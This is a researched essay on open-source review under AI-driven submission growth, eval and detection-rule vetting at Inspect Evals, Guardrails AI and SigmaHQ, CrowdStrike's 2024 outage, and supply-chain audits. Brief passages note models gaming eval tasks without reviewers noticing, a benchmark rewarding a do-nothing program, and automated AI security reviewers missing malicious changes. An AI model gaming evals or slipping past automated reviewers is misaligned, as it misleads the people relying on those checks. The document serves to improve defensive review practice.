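The increase averaged fewer than two pull requests per project per week, though some projects had far more. At Kibana, a tool for displaying data, the average number of weekly pull requests rose from 364 to 545. People who submitted only once to a project accounted for about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests, and repeat contributors accounted for the rest.

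Afroz and colleagues could not tell which pull requests involved AI, and they had no comparison group. Their estimate therefore includes the effects of anything else that changed in 2025.

A second study, *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026), counted only pull requests that maintainers called "slop", the usual insult for low-quality AI output. A search of pull request titles and labels in 10,000 popular repositories found 1,786 cases up to the end of July 2026, more than half of them from the last three months.

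Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any pull requests that a maintainer had called slop. Click, a Python library for building command-line programs, and Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running language models, together accounted for 42% of the cases. Many guardrail classifiers depend on Transformers. The true number of cases must be higher, because a maintainer can close a bad pull request without calling it slop. But the concentration suggests that a typical project's experience is very different from that of the projects in the news.

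### Acceptance, review time and abandonment

Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests. This doesn't show how often they accept AI-generated work in general, because they had already judged these pull requests to be bad. Afroz and colleagues found that the overall merge rate in 2025 was only about 1% below the forecast, but the rate for one-time contributors was 18% below, a fall from roughly one in two to two in five. One-time contributors' pull requests may have got worse, or maintainers may have become warier of strangers.

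Half of the rejected "slop" pull requests were closed within about six hours, but the maintainer may have looked at each for only 30 seconds. None of these studies measured how long anyone spent reading.

Raskin and colleagues counted 141 rejections in which a maintainer cited the project's AI policy, 117 in which the only reason was that the work looked AI-generated, and 439 with no stated reason. Maintainers suspected malicious code in only three cases. They seem to have been protecting their time, and a malicious change that looked carefully made would not have attracted the same suspicion.

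When AI-generated code is properly reviewed, it may need more review than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. It also cites Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-generated pull requests received no review.

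*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) attributes 12.3% of rejections to automatic closure after a period of inactivity. The contributor isn't always to blame for the inactivity. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research by Li and colleagues in which pull requests also stalled because nobody on the project replied.

### Rules on AI-generated contributions

In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) checked 1,000 popular projects and found written AI policies in 118. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 22% discouraged them. 51% required contributors to disclose AI use, and 74% required a person to take part, usually by reviewing and understanding the code. Several policies required disclosure only for "significant" or "meaningful" use of AI, without defining either word.

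A policy does not keep bad contributions away. Transformers had more "slop" pull requests than any other project in Raskin's data, although its policy welcomes AI-assisted work if contributors coordinate it with the maintainers, limit its scope and verify it. In that dataset, only 14% of authors disclosed AI use when they submitted. Two-thirds linked their pull request to an existing issue, so the common rule that every change needs an issue would have stopped at most a third of the pull requests.

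Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, who said they were more willing to review an AI-generated change if it was limited in scope and tested, and if its author answered questions and would take responsibility for it after the merge. These answers are self-reported, and a tired reviewer may be less patient in practice.

Afroz and colleagues asked 229 practitioners how likely they were to adopt each of 11 responses to the extra work. Stricter automated checks were the most popular, with 73% likely to adopt them, followed by closing obviously bad submissions without review (71%). Expanding the group of people who sort submissions, the response that would most directly have added human time, was the least popular at 34%.

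### What curl, Godot and GitHub did

curl is a program and library for transferring data, used in phones, cars, televisions and much else. Its troubles began with vulnerability reports, messages that claim to have found a security flaw, which the same small team handles alongside pull requests. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that curl would stop paying for reports at the end of the month. He called this "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting". Afroz and colleagues write that the share of valid reports had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30.

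The slop reports had stopped by April. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the share of reports that were confirmed vulnerabilities had returned to 15–16%, though reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Ending the payments may have helped, but maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told him they saw the same trend, which suggests that better AI tools were a large part of the reason.

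Better reports brought more work, because a maintainer can dismiss a nonsensical report but has to fix a real bug. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and found that another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The last report was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

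Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, describes curl receiving 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as it used to get in two months. The project then refused all vulnerability reports in July, as it had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). The backlog the team feared did not appear. In the first week after reopening, curl received seven reports, one of which was a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. In October, curl began asking people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public, so that more people could help with them.

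In February 2026 Rémi Verschelde, one of the main maintainers of the open-source game engine Godot, called AI slop in pull requests "increasingly draining and demoralizing", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Open-source game engine Godot is drowning in 'AI slop' code contributions*. He said maintainers had to second-guess every pull request from a newcomer, several times a day.

The only figure from Godot measures disclosed AI use rather than workload. Outlook Respawn's *Godot draws clear line on AI assisted contributions* reports that contributors disclosed AI use in 47 of about 3,700 pull requests merged over two release cycles, or 1.3%. The figure excludes pull requests that maintainers rejected and AI use that contributors didn't disclose. Verschelde also said that maintainers examine disclosed AI work more closely because they trust it less. This is sensible, but it gives contributors a reason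 not to disclose AI use.

Godot's *Contribution policy 2026* (2026) calls pull request review the engine's largest bottleneck. The policy now requires anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests to get permission before submitting a new feature or a major reorganisation of the code, and it bans autonomous AI agents.

In February 2026, GitHub gave every project the ability to let only approved collaborators open pull requests, or to turn pull requests off entirely. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes these controls and explains that contributions have become easier to create but not to review. It acknowledges that restrictions can be hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith, and the controls are optional.

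### Does overload weaken vetting?

One argument is that when submissions increase, reviewers let in more bad changes because they have no more time than before and so give each submission less scrutiny.

The increase in submissions is well measured, though modest on average. The evidence that reviewers' time is fixed is weaker, because nobody seems to have tracked the same maintainers' hours from before 2025 to now. Godot's complaint about its bottleneck and the unpopularity of expanding the reviewing team both suggest that reviewers' time is fixed, but maintainers may be giving up evenings to keep pace.

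The third step is an inference, because an overloaded maintainer can read each change less carefully but can also leave changes waiting or reject more of them unread. Stenberg's account of the July pause mostly suggests that changes wait. He writes that the team could finally review pull requests that had been queued while vulnerability reports took up its time. The automated reviewers that Wang, Cheng and Xie tested did worse on large batches, but a person doesn't read a long queue all at once.

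Nobody has measured the last step directly. The fall in merge rates might seem to count against it, since maintainers are accepting a smaller share of what they receive. But the merge rate can fall while the number of bad changes accepted rises, as these invented figures show:

| | Before | More submissions, same scrutiny | More submissions, less scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good changes submitted, all accepted | 60 | 70 | 70 |
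| Bad changes submitted | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Share of bad changes refused | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Bad changes accepted | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Merge rate | 62% | 49% | 52% |

In the middle column, the number of bad changes accepted doubles even though reviewers are just as careful as before. A rise in accepted bad changes therefore wouldn't prove that reviewers had become less careful, and a lower merge rate doesn't prove that they have remained as careful.

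Older research cited by Rahman and colleagues links the share of changes reviewed, and the number of people taking part in review, to the number of defects found after release. This correlation fits the argument, but a badly run project may have both poor review and poor code. A better test would have people review again the changes that the same projects accepted in busy and quiet months, without knowing which were which. The Linux developers' second review of the Minnesota commits shows that this is possible, though it took dozens of volunteers.

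### The case for AI help and an open door

AI tools can also do some of the reviewing. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, compared 689 maintainers who began using GitHub's Copilot reviewer with 1,902 who did not. At any given moment, a person's pull request was about 4% more likely to be merged if Copilot had reviewed it, but a pull request from an automated account was about 21% less likely to be merged if Copilot had reviewed it. Most of these automated accounts do routine jobs by fixed rules.

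Maintainers who adopted the tool still had more work overall, handling about 10% more pull requests with 14% more review comments on each. Xu and colleagues conclude that the tool makes review more efficient but adds to maintainers' workload by attracting more code. However, maintainers chose whether to use the tool, and some may have adopted it because they were already getting busier. A faster merge could mean either that the tool answered the reviewer's questions or that the reviewer relied on it too much.

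A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic, was more hopeful in a comment on *High-Quality Chaos*. He said AI tools were finding bugs in HAProxy that were more than ten years old, and he expected that fixing them now would mean fewer rushed releases later. On this view, part of the present overload is a backlog that will eventually run out, although Stenberg points out that developers keep adding new bugs.

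A project that restricts outsiders loses little code at first. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Pinto and colleagues in which casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.7% of the commits. Some of those people would have become maintainers, however, so a project that turns them away to save time may later depend on one exhausted person, as XZ Utils did when strangers pressed Lasse Collin to share control of it.

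Outsiders also find flaws that a project's own team has missed. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic reported one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in years, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run code on a user's computer. The curl team confirmed it within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. A project can restrict pull requests to reduce the number of changes it has to review and still accept vulnerability reports like this one.

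Limits on newcomers do little against a patient attacker. Jia Tan had far more than three accepted changes before the first malicious one, and an AI agent like Kai Gritun can get fixes accepted quickly. Godot's threshold can reduce the number of large changes from people who don't know the code, but maintainers would still have to vet the fourth pull request as carefully as the first.

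## How projects screen contributed evals and detection rules

A project that collects evals or detection rules has to decide how much proof to require with each contribution and who checks it. Inspect Evals, the collection of community evals built on the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect framework, has changed its review requirements several times since 2024, and its maintainers have explained why. Its documentation gives no figures on how many mistakes each set of requirements caught, so the history is better evidence of what busy maintainers can keep up than of what works.

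### Open submissions and volunteer cohorts

Inspect Evals began in May 2024 as a handful of examples for the new framework, according to its *About the Register*. At the official launch that November, Allaire invited contributions and said the project had already merged evals from more than a dozen people.

Inspect Evals' maintainers preferred well-cited benchmarks from major AI companies or academic groups, with published results to compare against. The project's *Technical Contribution Guide* says they generally turn down evals that one person designed and nobody else has published or adopted. Screening this way saves time, but a good reputation is weak evidence of quality, since audits have found serious faults in some of the most popular benchmarks.

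Abbas and colleagues describe how the project also organised volunteers into five-week cohorts to keep up with new publications. One manager oversaw five to ten engineers, who rewrote published evals to run in Inspect. Before coding, each volunteer wrote a plan that covered the eval's scope, its scoring and how to verify the result. The manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan. A scoring mistake takes much less work to fix at this stage than after three weeks of programming.

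Volunteers then paired up to test each other's evals on part of the data. For every contribution, whether or not it came from a cohort, reviewers read logs of real runs to confirm that a leading model or a person could complete the tasks. Logs can reveal a broken tool that makes a capable model fail, or a shortcut that lets a model pass without doing the work. The scores also had to come within 5% of the published ones. Reviewers had to repeat the manual tests whenever an eval changed.

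Abbas and colleagues conclude that the cohorts brought in more contributions while maintaining quality. They don't compare error rates in cohort evals with those in other contributions, so this is the organisers' own impression.

By autumn 2025 the collection had more than 90 evals and too few people to maintain them. Arcadia Impact, which then managed the project, appealed for $50,000 and received it. It aimed to respond to each pull request within three days. To meet its targets 80% of the time, it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time (apparently per week) but expected to have fewer than 45. Funding appeals naturally emphasize shortages, and several contributors quoted in this one praised the fast reviews.

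According to the appeal, users told Arcadia Impact that they did not fully trust the evals and were repeating the quality checks themselves. Although the project had reviewed these evals before accepting them, users had found evals that crashed, tools that were set up badly, and models that gamed a task without anyone noticing.

### The long checklist

Inspect Evals' requirements for new evals grew into a long checklist. Its *Evaluation Checklist* required contributors to analyse the logs of each model tested and to supply a summary of the eval's quality and a report on its validity. The validity report covered whether the eval's name was accurate, whether the dataset suited its purpose and whether the scorer measured the right thing.

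A random sample of 100 logs was enough for large runs, although such a sample has only about a 63% chance of including a fault that affects 1% of runs.

The maintainers recommended using AI agents for much of this work and warned that doing it all by hand would take a lot of effort. Inspect Evals instructed the agents to leave a box blank if they had low confidence in the answer, and to write their questions in a separate file. A blank box is more useful than a doubtful tick because it shows the human reviewer where to look. This doesn't catch answers that are confident and wrong, but a human maintainer also reviewed the code before merging it.

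Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* contains some of the most useful advice for avoiding honest mistakes. It advises contributors to fix each dataset to an exact version, a step that was missing from Inspect's introductory example. They should also include a solver that always returns the right answers, to confirm that the scorer accepts them. Anyone who uses an LLM judge to compare systems should first check it against 50 to 100 human ratings. Errors should stop the eval so that broken code doesn't keep running unnoticed.

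### What the register checks

On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals, which by then had more than 120 evals, stopped accepting code for new ones. The maintainers said that evals sharing one package needed conflicting versions of other software, and that the full quality review had become too much to demand of every contributor.

Authors now keep new evals in their own repositories and submit a short file to a register. The project's website lists each registered eval with instructions for downloading and running it. The 120 or so older evals are still in the shared package.

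According to the Inspect Evals guide to its register, software first checks that a submission adds no more than ten evals and that its file has all the required fields. It then checks that the code is in a public GitHub repository, that the file gives the full identifier of a specific commit, and that no listed eval or task already has the same name. Nobody can waive these checks, so submitters have to fix any failures.

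Anthropic's model Claude then reviews the code if the submission is a new eval or a change that points to different code, renames or moves a task, or edits the title or description. If Claude flags a problem, the submitter can fix it or appeal, and a maintainer can override Claude, even on a security issue. The maintainer does this by commenting on the pull request, which leaves a record. Overrides are necessary because automated reviewers raise false alarms. For example, Claude checks for arbitrary shell commands, which a legitimate cybersecurity eval may well need to run.

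Before merging, a reviewer also contacts the people named as the eval's maintainers. This should alert authors if a stranger has submitted their work.

| Check | What it confirms | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | The listing is complete and in the right format | Whether the reported scores are true |
| Public repository | Anyone can read the code | Whether the author will maintain it |
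| Exact commit | The listed code cannot change unnoticed | Whether the data it downloads can change |
| Duplicate names | No other listed eval or task has the same name | Whether another eval asks the same questions |
| Task and runnability (Claude) | The code defines the named tasks, each with a dataset and a scorer | Whether the eval runs to the end and scores correctly |
| Description (Claude) | The title and description match the code | Whether the eval measures the intended ability |
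| Security (Claude) | Claude found no cryptocurrency mining, credential theft, arbitrary shell commands or model-written code running outside isolation | Anything Claude missed |

For the runnability check, as the guide describes it, Claude confirms that the code contains the necessary parts, but no step runs the eval. A benchmark that rewards a program for doing nothing, as τ-bench did, could pass every check on the list.

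The register also does little about inflated claims. A listing can include results, but none of the checks reproduces them. If someone later changes only the results, Claude does not review the change.

Pinning to an exact commit protects users, as the Trivy attack showed, but a pinned eval may still download a dataset that someone has since edited. *About the Register* lists fixed versions of outside files as one of four requirements, but the user guide lists only the other three. Neither the software nor Claude is described as checking for fixed versions, so users should do so before comparing scores from different months.

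The security review deserves only modest trust because automated reviewers have missed many malicious changes in experiments. A newly registered eval is safer to run on a machine without valuable credentials.

### Quality or accessibility

The maintainers describe the register as a compromise between quality and accessibility. Users want reliable evals, but thoroughly reviewing every submission discourages contributors and takes more time than the project has. Under the new system, most quality checks don't block a submission. Users see the results and decide how much they matter.

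There is a good case for this. The old rules excluded most evals by unknown individuals, some of which must have been useful, and contributors had to do days of paperwork for an eval that few people might ever run. Installing evals separately also prevents an update to one from breaking another. And users had not fully trusted the mandatory review.

The main drawback of leaving checks to users is duplicated work, one of the problems Inspect Evals set out to solve. Suppose a proper check takes ten hours (an invented figure). If 15 organisations use an eval and each checks it separately, they spend 150 hours on work the maintainers could have done in ten. If only one organisation uses it, a central review saves no time. It would make sense to review the most widely used evals centrally and leave the rest to their users, but the project's published plans don't include prioritising evals by popularity.

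Some users will also skip the checks. A government analyst who finds a registered eval on the same website as the reviewed ones may assume that somebody has tested its scorer. The maintainers planned to show how well each eval meets their standards, and they are considering minimum standards for admission. A visible label such as "scorer not independently tested" would help more than an overall quality score, because good documentation could raise the score of an eval with a serious fault.

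Nobody seems to have compared the number of mistakes in registered evals with the number in the older collection. Auditing a random sample of 20 from each, without telling the auditors which group an eval came from, would give a first idea of how many more mistakes get through the lighter checks.

### Pull requests by approval only

The project later restricted changes to its existing evals too. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the collection. Its page for the 23 November release, *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), has a notice that the project accepts pull requests only from pre-approved contributors. The notice gives no start date, but it also appears on the page for the 25 September release, *inspect-evals 0.22.0*. The *Technical Contribution Guide*, which was updated after the May change, still welcomes bug fixes from anyone. The rule therefore probably took effect between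 May and September 2026.

Outsiders who find a fault must now open an issue and upload logs that show it. The maintainers review the logs to judge how serious the fault is and what caused it. GitHub's newer controls make such a restriction easy to enforce.

Asking for logs is a good way to screen bug reports. An AI tool can write a plausible report in seconds, but producing a log normally means running the eval. The log shows what the model did and how the scorer graded it, so the maintainers can confirm the fault without running a stranger's code. But they have to write every fix themselves, even one-line corrections that an outsider could have sent, and the notice doesn't explain how to become an approved contributor.

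It is also unclear how the rule applies to the register. The user guide tells authors to open a pull request, but *About the Register* points them to an issue form, which would fit the new rule better.

The older guide was less strict about AI-generated work. Agents could open pull requests only as drafts, and a person had to review and test the code before asking for a maintainer's attention. Contributors also had to write their own replies to human reviewers. The guide has no figures on how many people complied, and Generality Labs hasn't said whether AI-generated pull requests led to the stricter rule.

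### An eval project and a guardrail project for comparison

LM Evaluation Harness, another open-source collection of tests for language models, still takes new evals as pull requests. Its contribution guide is much less demanding than the old Inspect Evals checklist. Contributors should run the eval on a publicly available model, share the results and compare them with published ones. They must also sign a licence agreement, though this isn't a quality check.

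Asking for a publicly available model is a good idea because anyone who has downloaded its weights can repeat the test years later, while a company can change or withdraw a model that it offers only through its own service. The guide does not specify how close the results must be, so the reviewer has to decide. Like Inspect Evals, the project does not report in this guide how many faulty evals the comparison has caught.

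Guardrail projects can be less explicit about what they accept. Guardrails AI, whose library was compromised by attackers in May 2026, lets outsiders write validators, small programs that check a model's input or output for one problem, such as toxic language. *The Guardrails Hub* lists 65 of them. Guardrails AI's *Validators* explains how to submit one with a command-line tool or, for more complex validators, a Google form. It states no acceptance criteria and doesn't require a detection rate or a false positive rate.

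A user can't tell from these instructions whether a listed validator has passed a security review, a performance test or neither, though the company may well review submissions privately.

Guardrails AI announced in a guide to version 0.11.0 that it would retire its private validator registry, with a final cutoff of 6 August 2026, and publish the validators as ordinary packages on PyPI. Users no longer need an account key to install validators, and they can pin exact versions with standard tools. Outside researchers can also inspect the packages more easily, but none of these changes shows whether a validator works.

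LiteLLM has a clearer procedure, but it is for developers who want to add guardrails to a system their own organisation runs. According to *Team Bring-Your-Own Guardrails*, each submission stays "pending review" until an administrator approves or rejects it, and only approved guardrails become active. The documentation doesn't specify what the administrator should test.

### How security projects review detection rules

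Detection rules are easier to test than evals because a rule either matches a given piece of text or doesn't. Security teams have also shared them for much longer. SigmaHQ maintains more than 3,000 rules for finding suspicious activity in computer logs. The rules use a common format, Sigma, which other software can translate for many commercial monitoring products. SigmaHQ's list of related projects already includes a rule format for threats to AI agents, such as prompt injection, with a tool that converts its rules to Sigma.

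A submission has to follow a fixed structure. The *Rule Creation Guide* for Sigma includes fields for the author, the date, the type of log, the pattern to match and the severity. Another field is for possible false positives, so the author has to think about which harmless activity might trigger the rule. The answer is only a guess, but a reviewer can test it. The author's name is also useful later, since SigmaHQ's *Pull requests* shows a label for changes that need information from the rule's original author.

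Each contributed rule goes through automated checks and review by other detection specialists. Rules have a status of experimental, test or stable, so users can see how mature they are. In June 2024, a bot opened a pull request to promote a group of older rules from experimental to test.

A detection rule's age is reasonable evidence about its false positives. If many organisations have used a rule for a year, someone who got too many false alarms would probably have reported them, and SigmaHQ has a standard form for doing so. But age provides little evidence about missed attacks, since a rule that never matches anything could go years without a complaint.

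The security company Splunk instead labels its detection rules based on testing. In Splunk's *Status of detection analytics*, "production" means Splunk has fully tested a rule against data from the attack it is meant to detect. "Experimental" means no such data are available, either because Splunk could not simulate the attack or because the data are too sensitive to publish. A guardrail project could easily copy these labels, and users would learn more from them than from a rule's age.

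The Core Rule Set is a collection of rules for filtering attacks on websites. The project's *Contribution Guidelines* state that contributors should submit each rule with positive tests, which it must match, and negative tests, which it must ignore. In one positive test, a web request contains a hidden command to read a system's password file, and the test passes only if the log shows that the right rule matched. The tests stay in the repository, so maintainers can run them again after every later change.

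Contributors still choose the examples, as the volunteer did in the invented bank chatbot case, so a reviewer should add at least one example of their own, preferably one close to any exception the contributor has made.

The project also handles rules that catch more attacks but raise more false alarms well, by sorting rules into "paranoia levels". Level 1 is the default, and contributors should avoid adding rules there that might block legitimate requests, even if some attacks get through. At level 4, rules should miss nothing, and users accept more false alarms. A maintainer can put an over-sensitive rule at a higher level instead of rejecting it or imposing it on everyone.

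Contributors must also keep their patterns readable. According to the guidelines, people who try to make a pattern faster often change its meaning by accident, so the project prefers clear patterns and uses a tool to optimise them. It also bans several advanced features, partly because some patterns take so long to evaluate that an attacker could use them to overload the system. Both rules make sense for guardrails that use pattern matching.

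The SigmaHQ, Splunk and CRS project pages describe what each project requires, but give no figures on how many bad rules their reviews catch or miss. The best argument for testing rules is a well-documented failure.

### CrowdStrike's faulty rule update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its monitoring software for business computers. The update, written by CrowdStrike's own staff rather than an outside contributor, consisted of detection rules. It crashed more than eight million devices, as Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports.

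The fault had been present since February, when CrowdStrike added a new template for rules about communication between Windows programs. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template had 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed because every earlier rule had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never looked up the missing value.

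One of the new rules in July required a specific value in field 21. CrowdStrike's automated validator was also written for 21 values, so it approved the rule. The software on customers' computers then tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows why the company felt safe. The template had passed a stress test in March, four earlier rules had worked without trouble, and staff trusted the validator. This evidence, though accurate, didn't concern the part that failed. The 12 automated test cases had the same gap because each also used a wildcard in the last field. CrowdStrike now tests every field with a specific value and tests each new rule before release.

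The company had been much more careful with code. It released new versions of the software to its own employees first, then to early adopters, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. Rules skipped these stages because they were configuration data and needed to go out quickly. An open-source maintainer may be tempted to make the same distinction and approve a change to a pattern file without the careful review they would give code.

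CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, too late for the computers that had already received it. If the company had staged the release, sending the update to 1% of those computers first and stopping when they crashed, about 80,000 would have failed instead of eight million. The first stage could have been short, because the computers crashed the next time Windows sent the software a relevant message.

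Even an urgent rule should go through a first stage, but that stage should be short because most users remain exposed to the attack until they receive the rule. CrowdStrike now releases rules in stages and lets customers choose when and where to receive them.

Staged release works best for faults that people notice. CrowdStrike designed its stages to reveal crashes, slow computers and sudden increases in false alarms. A rule that misses attacks causes none of these and would pass every stage. To catch these misses, a project can run the old and new versions on the same traffic and have someone read whatever only the old version flagged. In the bank example, that would have meant reading 215 answers, 15 of which leaked a real Social Security number.

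## Auditing methods from security-critical and safety-critical open source

Linux distributions, browser makers and medical-device companies have been vetting code they didn't write for much longer than guardrail and eval projects have. Each of their methods tests something narrow, such as whether a package matches its source, and people can easily mistake a passing result for general proof that the software is safe.

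### Reproducible builds: does the package match the source?

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. To check a release package, a second party finds the commit it came from, sets up the same tools, runs the build and compares the two files' hashes. If the hashes differ, the checker unpacks both files to find the differences. Tampering with the build system, or uploading a malicious package with a stolen token, should produce a mismatch unless the attacker also changed the source.

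The reproducible builds effort began in Debian and later spread to other projects, including F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, according to *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026). Older F-Droid apps are often hard to rebuild, so the best time to check reproducibility is at release.

Python packages are harder to check because their maintainers build them in many different ways. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from PyPI and three other registries without help from the developers. They counted a match if the code was the same and only details such as timestamps or generated metadata differed. Of the PyPI packages without a provenance record, 49.1% reached the comparison stage and 64.6% of those matched, which is about 32% of the group. The most common obstacle was finding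 the right commit.

Most mismatches probably have innocent causes. Solarin and colleagues identified 185 causes in 134 packages that were not bit-for-bit identical. Of those causes, 61% were different versions of build tools or other dependencies, files generated during release, or edits that the release process made to the source. In one case, the developers had used version 3.2.3 of a tool and the rebuild used 3.2.6. In an earlier round, explaining the differences took 30 to 60 minutes per package, which is too long for a volunteer to spend on every false alarm. A mismatch is more informative when a project's earlier releases all matched their source, as 40 of LiteLLM's did.

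Projects can make the check much easier. *No Snake Oil* (2026) cites research in which timestamps were the main reason PyPI packages failed an exact comparison, and *AROMA+* (2026) cites a study by Benedetti and colleagues in which nearly all packages across six ecosystems could become reproducible with modest changes. A guardrail project written purely in Python could probably become reproducible by using fixed timestamps and pinning its build tools. Compiled code is harder to reproduce because it depends on the compiler and the machine.

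None of these studies planted tampered packages, so they don't provide a detection rate for attacks.

### Signed provenance: who built it, and how?

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry standard that includes a format for recording which system built a package and from what source. Sigstore is a set of tools and public services for signing such records. On PyPI, the process works roughly like this:

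1. The maintainers tell PyPI which repository and which automated job may publish the package. PyPI calls this Trusted Publishing.
2. When the job runs, the build service gives it a short-lived token that identifies it.
3. Sigstore checks the token and certifies a temporary signing key for that job.
4. The job signs a statement that contains the package's hash, and a public log records the signature.
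5. PyPI publishes the signed statement, called an attestation, alongside the package. Users can then check that the hash matches and that the expected repository produced the package.

The method requires very little work from maintainers. They have no keys to manage, according to Sigstore, and PyPI (2024) generates attestations automatically for projects that publish from GitHub with Trusted Publishing and the standard upload tool. Trail of Bits, the security company that did much of the development, describes this default as a key design constraint in *Attestations* (2024). Even so, Solarin and colleagues found attestations for only 2.0–6.6% of packages, depending on the registry.

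Attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python library for computer vision. Attestations did not prevent the attack, but Martin-Jones, in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, credits them with helping responders audit the malicious activity during and after the incident.

Attestations could also expose a package that an attacker uploads directly with a stolen password. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* argues that users would have noticed something odd in one such attack if the project had used attestations and the users' lock files (exact lists of the packages to install) had recorded them. Attestations would not have helped with the October attack on LiteLLM, in which the project's own pipeline built and signed the malware. Provenance proves where a package came from but not that its producer had good intentions. SLSA explicitly excludes deliberately malicious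 producers from its scope, and it also does not cover code quality.

A genuine provenance record can list the wrong source. Solarin and colleagues found release jobs that edited the source and committed the changes before building, while the record listed the commit that had started the job. On PyPI, packages with provenance were 39.9 percentage points more likely to match their source than packages without it, even when the researchers ignored the provenance records. Using the records added only 3.6 points. Projects that adopt provenance therefore seem to have better build habits already, and a project that turned on attestations without changing anything else should expect a gain much smaller than 43 points.

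### Two-person approval: can one account act alone?

Under two-person approval, the hosting site blocks a change from being merged until someone other than its author approves it. The rule should also cover releases and build settings, and no administrator should be able to switch it off alone, as the attacker at LiteLLM did with a stolen token. An earlier version of SLSA's *Threats and mitigations* explains that an organisation's intent is difficult to define, so approval from two authorised people stands in for it.

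SLSA gives the example of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, where a contractor with repository access made a change that redirected money to themselves. A second reviewer could have caught the change. Google has long used an internal system to enforce review of its production software, which SLSA lists as a case study. In November 2025, SLSA (2025) added a Source Track, a set of levels for how projects write, review and manage their code.

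The main difficulty with two-person review is finding a second competent person, which the XZ Utils project could not do for years. *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) reports that 74.6% of about 147,000 repositories for JavaScript packages scored zero on an automated check for code review. Approval from two accounts also doesn't guarantee review by two people, since one attacker can take over both accounts, as happened at LiteLLM in October.

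### Shared audit records: has someone trusted read this version?

Mozilla developed cargo-vet, a tool for software written in Rust, and uses it for Firefox. It checks that every outside package a project depends on has a record showing that someone the project trusts has read that exact version. If a package has no such record, the check fails until someone reads the package or the maintainers write down an exception.

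To reduce the work, someone who has read version 1.4 can read only the changes in 1.5 and record that review, and a project can import records from other organisations, such as Google. Reviewers also read the published package instead of the code in Git. For a package like xz 5.6.0, the files they read would have included the altered build file.

Lins and colleagues suggest this kind of auditing as one defence against attacks like xz, but nobody seems to have measured how many malicious packages it catches. The reliability of the records depends on how carefully reviewers read the code, and a project that adopts the tool late may start with a long list of exceptions. Most guardrails and evals are written in Python, so they would need a similar tool, but a small group of projects could start with a shared file listing package versions, who reviewed them and when.

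### Paid outside audits: what do specialists find?

The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a nonprofit, arranges security audits for open-source projects. It finds a sponsor, agrees on the scope with the maintainers and hires a specialist company. The company reports privately, the maintainers fix what they can, and the report then becomes public.

In 2022, OSTIF arranged an audit of curl with a grant from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Trail of Bits spent several hundred hours on it, and the work led to two published vulnerabilities and a list of smaller problems. But in October 2023 the curl project disclosed a serious memory error that had been in the code since early 2020, including throughout the audit. A clean report from good specialists therefore doesn't prove that nothing is wrong.

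An audit also covers only one version of the code. If a guardrail project pays for 300 hours of expert reading and then merges 40 pull requests in the next three months, the report doesn't cover those changes, although users may still see an "audited" badge. The project would probably get more from the money by reserving some for a shorter review of later changes to the most sensitive files.

### Does a good Scorecard result mean better security?

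OpenSSF's Scorecard is a free tool that checks a GitHub repository for up to 18 security practices, such as code review and protected branches. It scores each practice from 0 to 10 and calculates a weighted average. Research on whether that average reflects actual security has produced conflicting results, so it may be an unreliable basis for choosing between two dependencies.

*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) studied 2,422 Python and JavaScript packages. Packages with higher security-practice scores had more reported vulnerabilities, about 0.5 more for each extra point. The score explained only about 4% of the variation, and models that used the individual practices explained at most 12%. Higher-scoring packages likely had more reported vulnerabilities partly because of popularity. The packages averaged 72 million downloads,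 and widely used packages attract more people who look for flaws.

Zahan and Williams later studied 146,951 JavaScript packages and counted open vulnerabilities in each project and its dependencies. This time they compared projects of similar age, size and popularity. Projects with above-median scores had about 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities, but they took longer to replace vulnerable dependencies, apparently by about 75 days. Larger and newer projects with high scores were faster.

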